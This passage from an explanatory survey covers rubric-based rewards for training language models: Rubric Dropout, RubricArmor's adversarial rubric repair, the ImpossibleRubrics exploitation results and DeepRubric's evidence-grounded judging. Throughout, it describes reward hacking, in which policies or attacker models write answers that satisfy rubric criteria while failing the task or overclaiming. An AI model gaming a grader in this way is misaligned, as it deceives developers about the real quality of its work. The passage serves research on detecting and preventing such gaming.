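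Random dropping works less well when a rubric's criteria overlap. One medical rubric had three criteria about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If the program drops each criterion half the time, it drops all three together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops the whole group at once. In the comparisons they report, held-out scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with block dropout than with ordinary dropout. The largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs, but in an earlier pair of runs with that setting, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

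Rubric Dropout reduces how much a model can gain from the judge's mistakes on individual criteria. In science, the share of criteria that only the training judge credited fell from 37% to 30%. The method does not correct the judge or add missing criteria.

### Refining the rubric before training

As a policy improves, its rubric may stop distinguishing between its plans. Once every plan in a group meets all the criteria, any difference in their scores comes from the judge's mistakes.

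Zhang, Wang and colleagues tackled this problem in *Chasing the Tail* (2025). *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their method as refining a rubric by looking for what distinguishes one high-quality answer from another. If only one of two excellent air-filter plans ignores the first week after each switch, a model could notice the difference and add a criterion about lingering colds. This fills gaps that matter mainly among good answers. But someone has to supply several strong answers, and the model comparing them has to recognise which differences matter.

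RubricArmor, the system that Yang, Zhang and colleagues built, looks for gaps by attacking the rubric:

1. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
2. A judge grades the answer. If the answer gets full marks, a second judge, which cannot see the rubric, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
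3. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The cycle stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

For the air-filter goal, the attacker might write a plan that meets all the positive criteria and stays within budget, but counts absences from the day of each switch. Adding the criterion "If classrooms change condition, allows for illness caught beforehand" would fix this. The narrower wording "Ignores the first week after each switch" would penalise a plan that never switches filters on and off, so the rubric would again favour one design.

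Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The rubrics grew only slightly in the process, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out flawed answers.

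They then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. The table shows scores on BiGGen-Bench, a set of general tasks with its own criteria.

| Policy | Before training | Rubric written directly | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 63.2 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 68.1 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
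| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 76.5 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Both methods beat rubrics written directly, but the differences between them are less than a point. RubricArmor also came first on most of the other measures, including those that adjust for length and formatting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The evidence would be stronger if the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and the evaluator, GPT-4.1, came from different model families.

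RubricArmor addresses missing and vague criteria. It doesn't change the judge, but a criterion that states exactly what to look for leaves the judge less room for error. It requires several extra rounds of model calls for each rubric before training. None of these tests involved research output, where an attacker would need enough expertise to invent a plausible bad study and the second judge would need enough to recognize its flaws.

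### What attacks reveal about generated rubrics

Qin and colleagues used attacks to measure weaknesses in rubrics, not to repair them. Each unanswerable question in their benchmark, ImpossibleRubrics, comes with a certificate listing what an honest answer may and may not claim. On 45 of the hardest questions, the attacker exploited between 36% and 98% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. When the researchers turned the certificates into rubrics, the attacker exploited none.

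Safe rubrics for these questions therefore seem possible. However, the test favoured the certificates, because the model that checked each answer for dishonesty also relied on them. Someone also has to work out what the evidence supports before writing a certificate, which is much of the work in research.

Detailed criteria did not always prevent exploitation. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging was exploited on 64% of the questions, and the detailed rubrics written by seven of the eleven models were exploited at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show an attacker what to include. If a criterion requires a figure, for example, the attacker knows to supply one, whether or not the evidence contains it.

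Adding an instruction that rubrics should reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming helped somewhat. Exploitation fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5. Only the reduction for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

A model's average is also not a reliable indication of whether a particular rubric can be exploited. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 questions, and on 27 questions the attacker exploited some of the six but not others. A developer would have to test the actual rubrics used for the reward.

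The attacks may overstate the danger when nobody is trying to cheat. In a small experiment, a model that could not see the rubric answered 18 of the questions five times each. On the 13 questions with at least one honest answer, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. Training would select for high scores more strongly than picking the best of five answers does, so it is uncertain whether the outcome would be closer to the attacks or to this experiment.

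### Rubrics that change with the policy

Even a rubric that has withstood many attacks may have a weakness that shows up only in training, so some developers revise the criteria as training proceeds. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues used a model to compare the policy's answers with reference answers and turn the differences into new criteria. For example, if the policy started writing "calculations confirm that twenty schools are sufficient" and the reference plan showed its working, the comparison could produce the criterion "shows the calculation", and the policy would no longer get credit for that sentence alone.

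Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train DR Tulu, an open deep research agent with 8 billion parameters. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own agent in *DEEPRUBRIC*. They report that DR Tulu's new criteria came from web searches and from the reports it wrote during training. In their tests on three benchmarks of long research answers and reports, DR Tulu's average score rose from 59.9 before reinforcement learning to 68.2 after 1,900 steps. The gain shows that training with such rubrics can improve research reports, but not how much changing the rubrics contributed, because the comparison has no version of DR Tulu trained with fixed ones.

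Updating the rubric during training can fill gaps and tighten wording that the judge has been interpreting too generously. But an update can address a trick only after the policy has started to use it, and only if the model writing the new criteria detects it. If that model treats the sentence about calculations as true, it won't identify a difference that needs a new criterion. The developer also has to pay for comparisons throughout training, and the reward becomes harder to interpret. A score of 0.8 at step 500 may represent better work than 0.8 at step 100 if the rubric has become stricter, or worse work if the new criteria are easy to satisfy.

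### Giving the judge the evidence

A judge that grades a factual claim from memory can accept a plausible error. In DeepRubric, the judge instead receives supporting passages for each factual criterion. Zhu and colleagues collect these passages before they have a question for the agent to answer:

1. A model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and divides it into narrower and narrower questions, retrieving documents for each. The result is a tree with about 39 end points.
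2. The model selects about five end points, merges them into one research question, and writes about seven criteria. The factual ones, 58% of the total, keep the passages that support them. The others concern reasoning, such as whether the report compares two explanations.
3. A second model checks that the question, criteria and evidence fit together. It revised 91.5% of the examples and discarded 7.9%.

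During training, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. For the air-filter question, a criterion might require the report to state the effect found in the published study. If a report said that absences fell by 21% when the study found 12%, a judge without the study might give full marks. A judge given the relevant passage could catch the error. This check is reference matching for a single fact. It suits a literature report better than a plan for new research, which has no result to look up.

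DeepRubric's seven criteria provide half of the reward. Another 20% depends on citations, including whether the cited passages support the claims they are cited for, and the remaining 30% depends on formatting and search tool use. The citation checks can catch some false claims that no criterion covers. DeepRubric therefore addresses both judge errors and rubric gaps, although a report can still omit something important that the criteria don't cover.

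Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics directly with 750 reports. They changed three to five facts in a copy of each report and had the same judge score both versions. With rubrics from the evidence trees, the judge scored the original higher in 93.9% of pairs, counting ties as half. With rubrics that a model wrote after searching for material on the finished question, it did so in 86.8%. The two sets of rubrics contained different criteria, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of showing evidence to the judge.

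Tree-based rubrics also did best in a training experiment that used the same questions with different rubrics. After 75 steps, the average score on the three benchmarks was 67.1 with tree-based rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics written after a search. Retrieving documents was evidently not enough to improve a rubric.

After 140 steps, the agent averaged 68.3, almost the same as DR Tulu, even though its own rubrics never changed. It wrote 71,680 reports in training, compared with DR Tulu's 486,400. The whole project cost about $1,700, including $180 for model calls, while Zhu and colleagues put DR Tulu's cost at $30,000 or more. Part of the cost difference comes from hardware and from searching stored documents instead of the live web. The two agents also trained on different questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether fixed or changing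 rubrics are better.

The evaluation was well separated from training. The benchmarks had their own criteria, and Gemini and GPT models did the judging, while a Qwen model had supplied the training reward. Three people with research experience also compared 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent had written them. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric's agent in 12 pairs and DR Tulu in 8, with 10 ties. On factual support, DeepRubric's agent won 15 to 7. If the agents were equally good, a margin at least that large would occur about 13% of the time, so this is only weak evidence for the new agent.

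Training for longer on the same questions did not improve the average score further. At 285 steps the average was 68.1, and the score on one benchmark, which tests answers about scientific literature, had fallen from 86.0 to 84.5. With twice as many questions, the average reached 69.4 at 280 steps. Adding new questions may be another way to delay over-optimisation, but Zhu and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of variety and did not test whether the agent had begun to exploit its judge.

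### Putting an evaluator's findings into the reward

A held-out evaluator's criticisms are an obvious source of better criteria. If specialists notice that a policy's plans don't address lingering colds, the developer should add a criterion about it. But once the policy has trained on that criterion, the specialists' approval is weaker evidence, because their opinions have shaped the reward even though their scores were never part of it.

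Suppose a policy's plans contain 20 kinds of fault and an evaluator can recognise 12 of them. The developer writes a criterion for each of the 12, and training removes those faults. The evaluator now finds nothing wrong, but eight kinds of fault remain. A second evaluator that also recognises 60% of faults, independently of the first, should find about five of the eight. The plans have improved greatly, but not as much as the first evaluator's results suggest.

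This example assumes that training doesn't change how often the other eight faults occur. It could make them more common, since the reward doesn't penalize them. The evaluator may also have been wrong about some of the 12. If it wrongly flagged comparing a classroom with itself, the new criterion would train the policy to avoid a sound design, and the evaluator's results would show this as an improvement. RubricArmor carries a similar risk, because each repair depends on what its second judge flags as a fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this judge's errors can pass into the rubric. The judge was a Gemini model that they did not use to score the trained policies.

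The developer needs a new evaluator whose criticisms have not influenced the rubric. Having the old evaluator grade new questions doesn't solve the problem, because it still has the blind spots and mistaken preferences that shaped the reward.

The practical solution is to split the evaluators into separate groups before training starts. The first group can criticise the policy's work repeatedly, and the developer can turn its findings into criteria. The second group sees only the final model. If the developer uses the second group's criticisms to revise the reward and train again, a third group has to evaluate the next version. Recruiting new groups is expensive when the evaluators are specialists, but the earlier groups remain useful for detecting regressions, because a fault they identified may return when the developer changes something else.
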